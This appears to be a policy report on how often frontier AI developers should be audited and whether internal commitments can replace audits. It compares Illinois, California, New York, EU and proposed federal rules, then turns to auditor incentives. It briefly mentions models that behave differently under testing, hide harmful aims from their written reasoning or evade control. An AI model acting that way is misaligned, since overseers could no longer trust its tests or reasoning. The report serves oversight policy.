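# Auditing frontier AI developers: how often to inspect, and whether internal commitments can replace inspection

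## What it means to audit an AI developer

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Several US state laws set the threshold by computing power, covering any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. These companies write their own safety rules, run their own safety tests, and have mostly checked their own compliance. In this report, an audit is an independent examination of whether a developer's claims are true and its practices meet a stated standard.

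It took about three years to go from voluntary safety pledges to a legal requirement for outside audits. Leading developers made such pledges at the White House in 2023, and that September Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for handling catastrophic risks from its models. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) counted twelve companies with a comparable document by May 2025. California, New York and the European Union passed disclosure laws, but according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), these mostly left developers to describe their own risk management. On July 6, 2026, the governor of Illinois signed the first law mandating yearly outside audits, which *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) describes as requiring leading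 labs to prove that they meet their own standards.

### Evaluation, audit and inspection

Suppose a developer announces that, before releasing a new model, it tested whether the model could help with biological weapons and found the risk acceptable. An outsider could check that claim in several ways.

An evaluation is a test of what a model can or will do. The evaluator might ask the model to plan or troubleshoot steps in growing a pathogen, and compare its answers with those of trained biologists. The result describes one version of one model under one set of conditions. The Center for Democracy and Technology, in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), calls it notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what the assessor intends. The evaluator must also trust that the model being tested is the one that customers get. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026),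 in *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage*, discuss this as the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose diesel engines ran cleaner whenever their software recognised an emissions test.

An auditor starts with a company's claim to have run a test, and checks whether the company ran it before release and on the version it released. The auditor also checks whether the company's frontier AI framework (its written rules for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk) calls for such a test, who read the results, and who decided that they were good enough. This involves reading release checklists and decision records, interviewing staff, and repeating a sample of the company's own tests to see whether the results match. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes all of this for what it calls a moderate-assurance audit, which takes months at least.

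An audit of an AI developer covers two questions, which Homewood and colleagues distinguish. Compliance is whether the developer follows its framework. Adequacy is whether the framework, and the way the company applies it, would keep the risk down. For example, a developer can comply fully with a framework that requires only an afternoon of testing and still know very little about its model.

An inspection is an examination by a public authority, or under its powers, that the developer cannot refuse. An inspector may want the same records as an auditor, but the company has no say over whether the examination happens or which records stay closed. Testing by a government body is not an inspection if it depends on the developer's agreement, as the UK AI Security Institute's pre-release tests of Anthropic's models do. A politician's questions are not an inspection either. In 2026 the Office of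 Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, published a follow-up letter to Anthropic about security incidents involving its models. The letter listed questions that the company had not fully answered, including which models and what time period were covered by the 141,006 test runs the company had reviewed. An inspector could have demanded the records of those runs.

A failure at Anthropic shows why these distinctions matter. The company runs classifiers, separate programs that block a model's answers when a conversation turns to building biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers did not run on traffic from the platforms where outside contractors chat with its models to produce training feedback. Some 50,000 people with this access generated about 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters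 off* (2026). A flag that Anthropic meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. Anthropic later had one of its models screen the transcripts. Its staff then read the 62 high-risk transcripts that were not explained by its own teams' work or by deliberate attack exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

An evaluator testing the public product would have found the filters working. An auditor who worked from the list in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report would have missed the contractor platforms too, because the report did not treat them as a possible source of risk. To have a decent chance of finding the problem, an auditor would need to ask for every route by which anyone reaches the models, then check the filters on each.

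Judging a company's reasoning is a different skill again. In May 2026 METR (2026), a research organisation best known for testing frontier models, reviewed the part of that February report in which Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR had access to non-public material and concluded that the report did not adequately support the claim, though the risk may well have been very low. In *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, Buck calls this kind of work evidence analysis, as distinct from fact generation, and finds it odd that Brundage and colleagues count both as auditing. Buck suspects that the skills differ so much that one organisation may have no reason to do both. That seems right about staffing, but an auditor can still commission evaluations and treat the results as one sort of evidence among others.

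Other sources use different terms. Homewood and colleagues use "review" when the standard is voluntary and reserve "audit" mainly for legal obligations. The Center for Democracy and Technology calls all such checks "third-party assessments."

### What counts as an internal commitment

An internal commitment is a rule or promise that a developer sets for itself, whether or not anyone can enforce it. People use the phrase loosely for at least four things: public pledges, published frameworks, internal controls and employees' norms. Strictly, only pledges and frameworks are commitments. Developers use controls to keep those commitments, and employees' norms give them a reason to do so. The most important difference among the four for designing an audit regime is how much of each an outsider can see.

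Anyone can read a public pledge. Anthropic lists several on its website, including the G7's code of conduct for AI developers and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the Seoul summit. Reading them doesn't show whether the company acts on them, and a pledge can be worded so generally that even an honest observer would struggle to tell.

A published framework is more specific, and outsiders can see when it changes. Anthropic has two. Its Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary, while its Frontier Compliance Framework, which dates from December 2025, exists to satisfy California's law and other regulations. The Next Web reported that by August 2026 the company had changed one of its thresholds for weapons risk from AI that could "significantly help" an attacker to AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The commentator Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, also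 noticed the change, and wrote of taking such documents seriously but no longer literally. Zvi expects a developer to adjust a threshold, or find a way round it, when a model crosses it in a way that looks harmless. Vague drafting makes this easier. OpenAI's first framework described its own risk thresholds as speculative, which Homewood and colleagues cite as a commitment that no reviewer could firmly test.

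Internal controls are the staff, procedures and records by which a company checks that it follows its own rules. Examples include a named person who must sign off a release, or a log of who switched off which filter and when. Outsiders see at most a general description of these controls. Anthropic, for instance, states that employees can report breaches of its scaling policy through an anonymous channel. The public cannot tell how many reports arrive or what managers do with them, but an auditor with access can. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in its engrossed text, has the auditor assess internal controls, including whether the senior people in charge have real authority.

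An internal norm is a motive inside the company, such as staff conscience or professional pride, that discourages breaking a rule even if no outsider would find out. Nobody can confirm it from a document, and the public sees only indirect evidence, usually a leak or a resignation. In September 2026 the Associated Press (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, was resigning over fears that his employer and OpenAI were racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Outsiders can infer that he held a norm strongly enough to give up his job for it, but not whether the colleagues who stayed share it. His resignation also leaves the company with one fewer person who does. Silence is no easier to interpret. Employees may keep quiet because all is well, or for the reasons that Homewood and colleagues collect: fear of retaliation, pay that depends on the company's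 success, and worry about breaching a confidentiality agreement.

### The case for outside checks

The developer knows more about its models and its conduct than any regulator does. Homewood and colleagues add that the gap also exists within the company, since the board and senior managers depend on what the people implementing the framework tell them. Anthropic, for example, had internal miscommunications about whether its training might lead a model to leave harmful aims out of its written reasoning. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk* reproduces the company's admission that these miscommunications became clear only when METR asked questions.

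Frontier developers' superior knowledge is a problem because their interests differ from the public's. They stand to lose less than the public from a bad release, so they have less reason to test carefully and may have reason to shade the results. An earlier release also brings customers and a lead over rivals, and Brundage and colleagues describe the pressure this puts on safety teams to narrow their work or approve a model too soon.

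Most of the harm would fall on people who had no part in the developer's decisions, which economists call an externality. In a passage of its August 2026 risk report that Zvi quotes, Anthropic estimated that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean expected damages of hundreds of billions of dollars or more. The event itself would do far more damage than that. No developer could pay for it, so the threat of having to pay cannot deter carelessness in proportion to the damage.

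Competition can make matters worse, because customers cannot tell a careful developer that pays for thorough testing from a careless one that makes the same claims at lower cost. Brundage and colleagues expect audits to help by making the difference visible.

The argument for outside checks is stronger than the evidence that they improve conduct. Homewood and colleagues cite research from other fields in which employees tended to perform better when they expected an audit, and sometimes told reviewers about problems they had kept from senior management. Within AI, Brundage and colleagues cite tests by the British and American government institutes, which found safety problems that developers fixed before release. But those developers had volunteered, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how a company with something to hide would respond.

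### The case for fewer

Audits take money and staff time. Managers negotiate the terms, lawyers vet documents, engineers sit for interviews, and the fees rise with the auditor's hours. Some of this burden stays the same however narrow the audit is, so it falls hardest on smaller developers, as Homewood and colleagues note. Deeper audits also cost more. The lightest audit that Brundage and colleagues propose takes a few weeks, while the deepest are continuous.

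Good auditors are also scarce. Homewood and colleagues compared six kinds of firm and found that none was strong in every area. The specialists in AI evaluation had no experience of compliance reviews, while the big accounting firms had plenty but knew little about frontier AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes the wider field of AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc. A regulator who demands more audits than competent people can perform will get bad ones, and a bad audit that ends in a clean result may be worse than none, because it makes everyone less vigilant.

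Giving an auditor access to security plans or a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) also creates another way for them to leak. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. That is not many for two decades, but a frontier model is a more valuable target than most of those companies had, and a thief who gets the weights can run the model without any of the developer's safeguards.

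Delay is the objection to audits that developers feel most directly. If a release has to wait for an auditor, the company loses sales and falls behind any rival that does not have to wait. Even then, Brundage and colleagues warn, changes to the model or the software around it can make the audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks. This is a good argument against relying on one slow, heavy audit, but if anything it supports auditing more often.

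A regulator therefore has to decide how often to audit a developer and how far the developer's internal commitments can justify auditing it less. The audit rate is the probability that a developer faces an audit in a given period. If the rate is too low, a developer that complies only when compliance is in its interest will risk breaking the rules, and if it is too high, the regime wastes scarce auditors. How far internal commitments can lower the rate depends largely on whether the regulator can observe them. Pledges are easy to see, but they are also easy to make. Norms may do more than anything else to keep a company honest, but no regulator can observe them directly. An outsider can examine controls, but only with the kind of access that an audit provides, so a regulator would have to audit a developer properly at least once to learn that it could safely audit that developer less.

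## What current laws and agreements require

Illinois will require yearly outside audits starting in 2028. California and New York require developers to disclose how they manage risk, but not to let an auditor check how they do it. The European Union has given a public authority the power to examine models itself. US federal law does not require outside audits, though a pending bill would go further than any state has.

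### The Illinois audit

The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Public Act 104-0538), as the Illinois General Assembly passed it, has two tiers. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts to train a model above the 10^26 threshold, and later fine-tuning counts towards the threshold. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million, together with its affiliates, in the previous calendar year. Only large developers need an auditor. Smaller ones must still publish basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk.

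The Act covers only catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. The Act therefore does not require an auditor to look at privacy, discrimination or harm to individual users.

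The Act has several starting dates, so law firms give different ones. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. From that day, large developers must register with the state's emergency management agency, and all frontier developers must report serious incidents. The duties to write and follow a frontier AI framework and to hire an auditor begin on January 1, 2028. A company that first qualifies as large after that date, or shortly before it, must hire an auditor within 90 days of qualifying.

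Even then the timetable is loose. A large developer must "annually retain" an auditor, but the Act doesn't specify when the auditor must finish or what period the audit must cover. A company that hires its first auditor in January 2028 might not have a report until late that year or afterward. Illinois has set the annual probability of an audit at one, which everyone knows in advance, but has left open how much of the year's conduct each audit examines.

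The auditor checks compliance with section 10 of the Act, which deals with frameworks and reporting. Under that section a large developer must follow its own framework, so the audit covers whether the company did what it had promised to do. It also covers several smaller duties:

- reviewing the framework every year, and publishing any material change within 30 days, with a justification;
- publishing a report with each new model that summarises the risk assessments and their results;
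- sending the state a summary, normally every three months, of catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of its models;
- making no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework.

None of these requirements sets a limit on acceptable risk. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including its risk thresholds, its safeguards and the security of its model weights, but the company picks the thresholds. In Homewood and colleagues' terms, this is an audit of compliance, not adequacy. A clean report would show that the developer kept its promises, which is worth knowing, but not that the model is safe. Auditing a company against its own promises also gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise less. A developer can also rewrite an inconvenient rule during the year and publish the change, and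 the auditor would presumably judge its later conduct by the new version.

The rules on reporting incidents are in section 15 and the protections for whistleblowers are in section 20. Both fall outside section 10, so the audit need not cover whether a company reported its incidents or whether staff can safely complain, though an auditor could look at both when assessing internal controls. The incident rules are also weaker than they first appear, because the theft of a model's weights triggers a report only if it results in death, bodily injury, or another listed harm.

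The bioweapon filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms did not run for almost a year. Under the Act, giving outsiders a model mainly so that they can help develop it does not count as deploying it, so the report that accompanies each new model would probably not have covered those platforms. An auditor would have had a clear duty to check the filters there only if the company's written framework covered access to the model through those platforms.

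### What the Illinois auditor sees and who sees the report

The auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes under the Act. To protect trade secrets, security and public safety, the developer may require confidentiality, forbid notes and copies, and make the auditor read documents on its premises. The Act does not let the developer use these restrictions to withhold necessary material altogether.

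The Act gives the auditor a right to "materials" but does not mention interviews with staff or direct access to a model. A cooperative company will offer both, but one in dispute with its auditor could argue that the Act requires neither. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, though neither may have a financial interest in the other and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must also follow generally accepted auditing standards, which exist for financial audits but mostly do not for audits of frontier AI.

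The report must state whether the developer substantially complied, describe any material deviation and the reasons for it, and recommend improvements. It must also explain the auditor's methods, disclose conflicts of interest, list everyone who took part and include the lead auditor's signature. The "detailed assessment" of internal controls is the most useful part for anyone hoping to audit less often, because it would give outsiders a yearly description of those controls by someone with access.

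Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. The developer makes the redactions itself, but it may remove only what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must also describe what kind of material it removed and why. It must keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is in use, plus five years.

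The Act's wording has led summaries to disagree about whether the state gets the full report. Section 10 lets the agency and the attorney general see the report "with redactions" on request. Section 15 exempts any unredacted audit report those officials possess from public-records requests. The drafters evidently expected the state to receive some full copies, but no provision requires a developer to provide one. The attorney general might obtain one in a lawsuit, but would first need grounds to sue, and some of those grounds would be in the redacted pages. This seems to me the Act's most serious gap, and it would be easy to close.

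The Act's main civil penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue for it, and the Act gives private citizens no right to sue. A developer can violate the Act by failing to have the audit, report an incident, or comply with its own framework, or by making a false statement. After a hearing, the emergency management agency can itself impose a penalty of $1,000 for each day that a large developer fails to register or to correct false information in its registration. The Act does not penalize a developer for a bad audit report alone, but the attorney general can use a report that describes a material deviation as evidence of a violation.

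The fines are small for these companies. A developer that only just qualifies as large has annual revenue of $500 million, so the maximum first fine is 0.2% of that, and the share shrinks as the company grows. If the audit deters anyone, it will mostly be because customers, investors and newspapers read the published report, which makes the redactions more important.

Section 17 of the Illinois Act lets developers avoid duplicate regulation. The state agency must designate federal laws, regulations or guidance that are at least substantially equivalent to the Act, and a developer may then declare that it will comply with one of those instead. If the developer fails to meet the federal standard, it also violates the Illinois Act. To qualify, a federal rule must require independent audits of a developer's risk assessments and incident reporting. As of December 2026, no federal rule met this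 condition.

### California and New York require disclosure without an audit

Illinois borrowed much of its wording from California. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, became law on September 29, 2025. Its central provision, in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, requires a large frontier developer to write, implement, comply with and publish a framework, and Illinois later used nearly the same words. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists the law's other main parts: transparency reports, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and plans for a public computing cluster. The list does not include an audit, though two other California measures, SB 813 and AB 1405, deal with auditors. The attorney general enforces SB 53 through a civil penalty (Morrison Foerster, 2025), which the statute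 caps at $1 million per violation.

The reasoning behind SB 53's design is called "trust but verify", a phrase from an earlier state report on frontier AI policy. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, explains that a legislature that acts too early may lock in rules that don't work, while one that waits may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is a way to gather evidence in the meantime. Developers know the most about their models, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and requires them to disclose their reasoning. Government bodies then check the claims.

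I find the first half of that bargain easier to locate in the law than the second. California learns about a developer's conduct from documents the developer writes, incidents it reports, and employees who come forward. A penalty for false statements helps only when someone discovers that a statement is false. The Carnegie paper acknowledges these limits. It calls SB 53 a first step and recommends that California strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and ensure that the government gets enough information on serious incidents.

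The writers also disclose where they work now. One, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has joined Anthropic, and another has joined the California office that helps carry out the law. A member of the advisory group has gone to OpenAI. These moves are relevant when weighing a case for trusting companies first, though they are hard to avoid in such a small field and don't make the argument wrong.

Governor Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on December 19, 2025, after agreeing with legislative leaders to rewrite it in 2026. According to the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), the agreed changes replaced a threshold based on computing cost with a $500 million revenue threshold, lowered the penalties, and created an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

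New York's law covers developers in much the same way as the laws of California and Illinois. It does not cover companies that only use, host or build on other people's models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). According to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*, developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if someone's life is in imminent danger, and large developers must send the office confidential summaries of internal risk every quarter.

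Summaries disagree about whether New York also requires an audit, but it probably does not. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the article that lawmakers first passed and substitutes a new one with ten sections, running from definitions to rulemaking authority. None has a heading about audits. One of them could still contain an audit requirement, but Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require annual independent audits, which would be wrong if New York had required them six months earlier. Some of the disagreement may come from summaries of earlier versions of the bill.

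New York's choice of regulator may matter more in the long run. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the original act would have given the attorney general access to a developer's unredacted safety protocol. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which has long experience of examining the companies it regulates, now oversees the law and receives the reports. AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does*, a secondary account, adds that developers must keep records for the office to examine, and puts the penalties at $1 million for an initial violation and up to $3 million for later ones. If the office has that power and uses it, New York could end up closer to real inspection than Illinois without requiring an audit, but the office has yet to start work and it is far from certain that both conditions will be met.

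### The EU's power to inspect

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, includes a power of inspection. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The strictest duties apply to companies that provide models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. These companies must test their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

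The Commission can enforce these duties in stages, mostly through the AI Office. It can request the documents that the Act requires a provider to keep, and any further information it needs to judge compliance. If this information is not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation, and may demand access to the model through its programming interface or by other technical means, including the source code.

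After that, the Commission can require the provider to comply, to reduce a serious risk that the evaluation has revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that gives misleading answers, refuses access or ignores a required measure faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum is €300 million, far more than any fine in the state laws. The 7% EU maximum that AlgeriaTech compares with New York's penalties applies to banned uses of AI, not to general-purpose models.

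The duties on providers began to apply on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began. It is unclear whether the Office had used any of its powers by December 2026. The Act does not require it to announce requests for information, so the lack of an announcement is weak evidence that it made none.

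The European Commission can investigate much further than the auditors developers hire under Illinois's approach, and developers cannot choose who inspects them. But unlike Illinois, the EU does not require a yearly evaluation, and the Commission has no obligation to inspect at all. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice can also expect less scrutiny. Providers therefore have to guess how often they will be audited when deciding how careful to be.

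### Voluntary arrangements in Washington

In early June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to counter cybersecurity threats from AI, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026). Its most relevant provision for auditing is a voluntary framework that gives the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release.

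It is debatable how voluntary this is in practice. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement. Yet on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. After seeing this, other developers may not feel free to decline a request for early access. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information on the framework, so outsiders know little about what officials look for.

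On September 29, 2026 Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a one-page document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The National Law Review sets out its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, with particular attention to cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems without authorisation.
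2. An internal team determines whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls, the monitoring and the detection of problems.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the reports from both the internal team and the outsiders, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The design is sensible, and in one respect it is better than the Illinois audit, because the outsider checks whether the controls work, which is harder to establish than whether the company followed its own document. But the accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", and it includes no penalty or supervising agency. It does not specify who counts as independent, how the auditor should test anything, or whether anyone outside the company will read the result. The phrase "auditor or evaluator"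 is also broad enough that a company could hire a firm to test one model, call the third layer complete, and never have an outsider look at its release decisions.

The companies accepted that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has encouraged "self-policing" in the industry and that it remains unclear how much oversight the companies would accept. The accord is best understood as a joint internal commitment by six companies, witnessed by a president.

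### The FRONTIER Act

A bill in Congress would replace such promises with legal duties. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan first published it in June 2026 as part of a broad draft, the Great American AI Act. On July 23, they introduced the draft's safety provisions separately as the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act. As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create two kinds of outside review, conducted by different people to answer different questions.

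One is a yearly compliance audit much like the Illinois version. It would apply to a developer that, over the previous three years, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. Counting spending makes sense because it would cover a well-funded laboratory that trains powerful models but sells too little to meet the Illinois revenue test. The auditor would have access to personnel and systems as well as materials, which removes the doubt about interviews. The developer could redact the published report, but it would have to send an unredacted copy of anything it redacted to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The Under Secretary would also set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a company could not pass its audit by promising almost nothing.

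The other review would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to retain an independent verification organisation, a federally licensed private body, to continuously assess whether the developer's framework and safeguards are adequate. The verifier would decide how often to report based on how severe the risks are and how fast they change, but would have to report at least every six months. Its report would go to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not see a finished draft first and negotiate the wording. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

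This is the only scheme described here in which a private auditor would have to judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough. The bill's standard would be hard to apply. It defines acceptable mitigation as enough to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the size and probability of both. A verifier would have to put some value on medical discoveries that haven't happened and compare it with the probability of a pandemic, which nobody can estimate well. The standard would also allow a more useful model to be more dangerous. I doubt that two competent verifiers would reliably reach the same answer, and a developer unhappy with a verifier's decision would have ample grounds to dispute it.

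The penalties are more serious than the states'. The maximum is $1 million per violation, but each day counts as a separate violation, so a 90-day breach could cost $90 million. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) also describes a power for the Secretary of Commerce to suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and renewal would require a new finding. Defying an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful defiance would be a crime. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds, so there would presumably be less room for improvised measures like the one in June.

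In exchange, developers would get one set of rules. The bill as introduced would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on transparency about catastrophic risk, audits or incident reporting, and the summary lists the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the targets. This could leave a gap in auditing, because the first federal compliance audit would come up to a year after enactment. If Congress passed the bill in mid-2027 and the ban on state rules applied at once, the Illinois audit due from January 2028 might never happen, and its federal replacement might not start until the summer of 2028.

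CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told lawmakers the company backs the bill's mandate for third-party audits. It was the first time OpenAI had supported a federal requirement of that kind. The part it supports, as CBS News describes it, is the harder one, in which an independent organisation judges whether safety protocols are rigorous enough. But a company spokesperson added that OpenAI has not endorsed the whole bill. The text is still changing, so supporting the principle commits the company to little.

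The text is changing a good deal. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that in September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought a combined package could reach a floor vote in December. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections. On November 19 Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would keep state laws that are stronger than the federal law and override only weaker ones. It would also expand independent verification and let federal officials order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards.

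In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), Lau, Frame and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. They also report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The full text was still unpublished on November 29, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

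At the start of December, the FRONTIER Act was still in committee and being rewritten. If it does not pass before the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, it lapses and must be reintroduced. Trahan's version may also have competition, because Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting his own bill on testing, auditing and disclosure (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). Either bill would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, and AP describes him as hostile to anything that might slow the industry.

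### The rules side by side

The table gives the position in early December 2026. The two FRONTIER Act rows describe the bill as introduced in July.

| Rule | Who audits | How often | Against what standard | Who sees the result | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act, audits from 2028 | An auditor the developer hires | Yearly | Section 10 of the Act, including the developer's own framework | The public and state officials, with redactions | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
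| California SB 53 | Nobody | No audit | Developer must follow its own framework | No audit report; the public can read the framework | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Nobody | No audit | Developer's published safety plan | No audit report; a state office receives risk summaries | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | The AI Office or experts the Commission appoints | No schedule | The Act's duties, and systemic risk | The Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
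| June 2026 executive order | The federal government, with the developer's agreement | Up to 30 days before a release | Not public | The federal government | None |
| White House Accord | An auditor or evaluator the company picks | No schedule | Whether the company's controls work | A committee of the company's board | None |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | An auditor the developer hires | Yearly | The developer's framework, subject to federal minimums | The public, with redactions; the Under Secretary, in full | $1 million per violation per day |
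| FRONTIER Act, verification | A federally licensed private body | At least every six months | Whether benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | The Under Secretary and the developer | $1 million per violation per day |

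## Choosing the auditor and deciding what it may see

Illinois has settled on yearly audits, but these deter a developer only if the auditor would find a violation and report it. The detection probability (d) is the probability that an audit finds an existing violation. A finding doesn't help the regulator unless the auditor reports it, so in practice d is the product of three probabilities: that the auditor's access includes the place where the violation is, that the auditor recognises it there, and that the auditor then reports it.

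Because d is the product of these three factors, it is low if any one of them is low. If an auditor can see 90% of the places where violations might be, recognises 70% of the violations there, and reports a third of those it recognises, d is about 0.21, and nearly four violations in five go unreported. Complete access would raise d only to 0.23, while complete honesty would raise it to 0.63. If the auditor were honest but could see almost nothing, improving access would matter more.

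### How a paying client gets good news

A regulator can send its own inspectors, let the developer hire a private firm, or have someone else assign and pay the private firm.

State inspectors, such as those of the EU's AI Office, can be influenced by career hopes and political pressure, even though they have no client to please. An inspector on a public salary may hope to work for the company later, and a government that is quarrelling with a developer, or courting it, can pressure its own inspectors. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors partly because they don't want to rely entirely on governments for technical expertise, capacity and speed.

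The easiest auditor to arrange is a private firm that the developer hires, and Illinois chose this model. But it gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. An audit turns up many things that one person would call a violation and another a misunderstanding, such as a test that finished two days after the release meeting, or an approval that an executive gave by message and nobody filed. An auditor who calls all of these violations will displease the client, who picks next year's auditor. After a few years, the strict firms have lost business to the lenient ones, even if no auditor ever took a bribe or decided to lie.

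A calculation with invented figures shows how strong an auditor's incentive to stay silent can be. An auditor expects to earn $10 million from a developer over the coming years, and reporting a serious violation would lower the chance of keeping the client by 30 percentage points. Reporting therefore has an expected cost of $3 million. If a cover-up has a 5% chance of being discovered, the auditor would have to lose more than $60 million on discovery before silence became the more expensive choice. A regulator can raise that penalty or the chance of discovery. It can also stop the developer from choosing its own auditor, which removes most of the cost of reporting.

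Rif Saurous, a METR staff member, told a state senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories, as CalMatters reported in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind AB 1405, has heard evaluators say, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in," according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). These remarks describe a temptation and are not evidence that an evaluator has softened a finding. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares the arrangement to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop for the rating they wanted.

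### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that a regulator can fix this comes from factories in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), ran a two-year field experiment in the state of Gujarat, which required polluting plants to have private auditors measure their emissions. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Working with the state's pollution regulator, the researchers took 473 plants and left about half under the old rules. For the others they changed several things at once:

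- They assigned the auditors at random.
- A central pool, not the plant, paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Technical staff returned to a random sample of plants soon after the audit and repeated the measurements, a step known as back-checking.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

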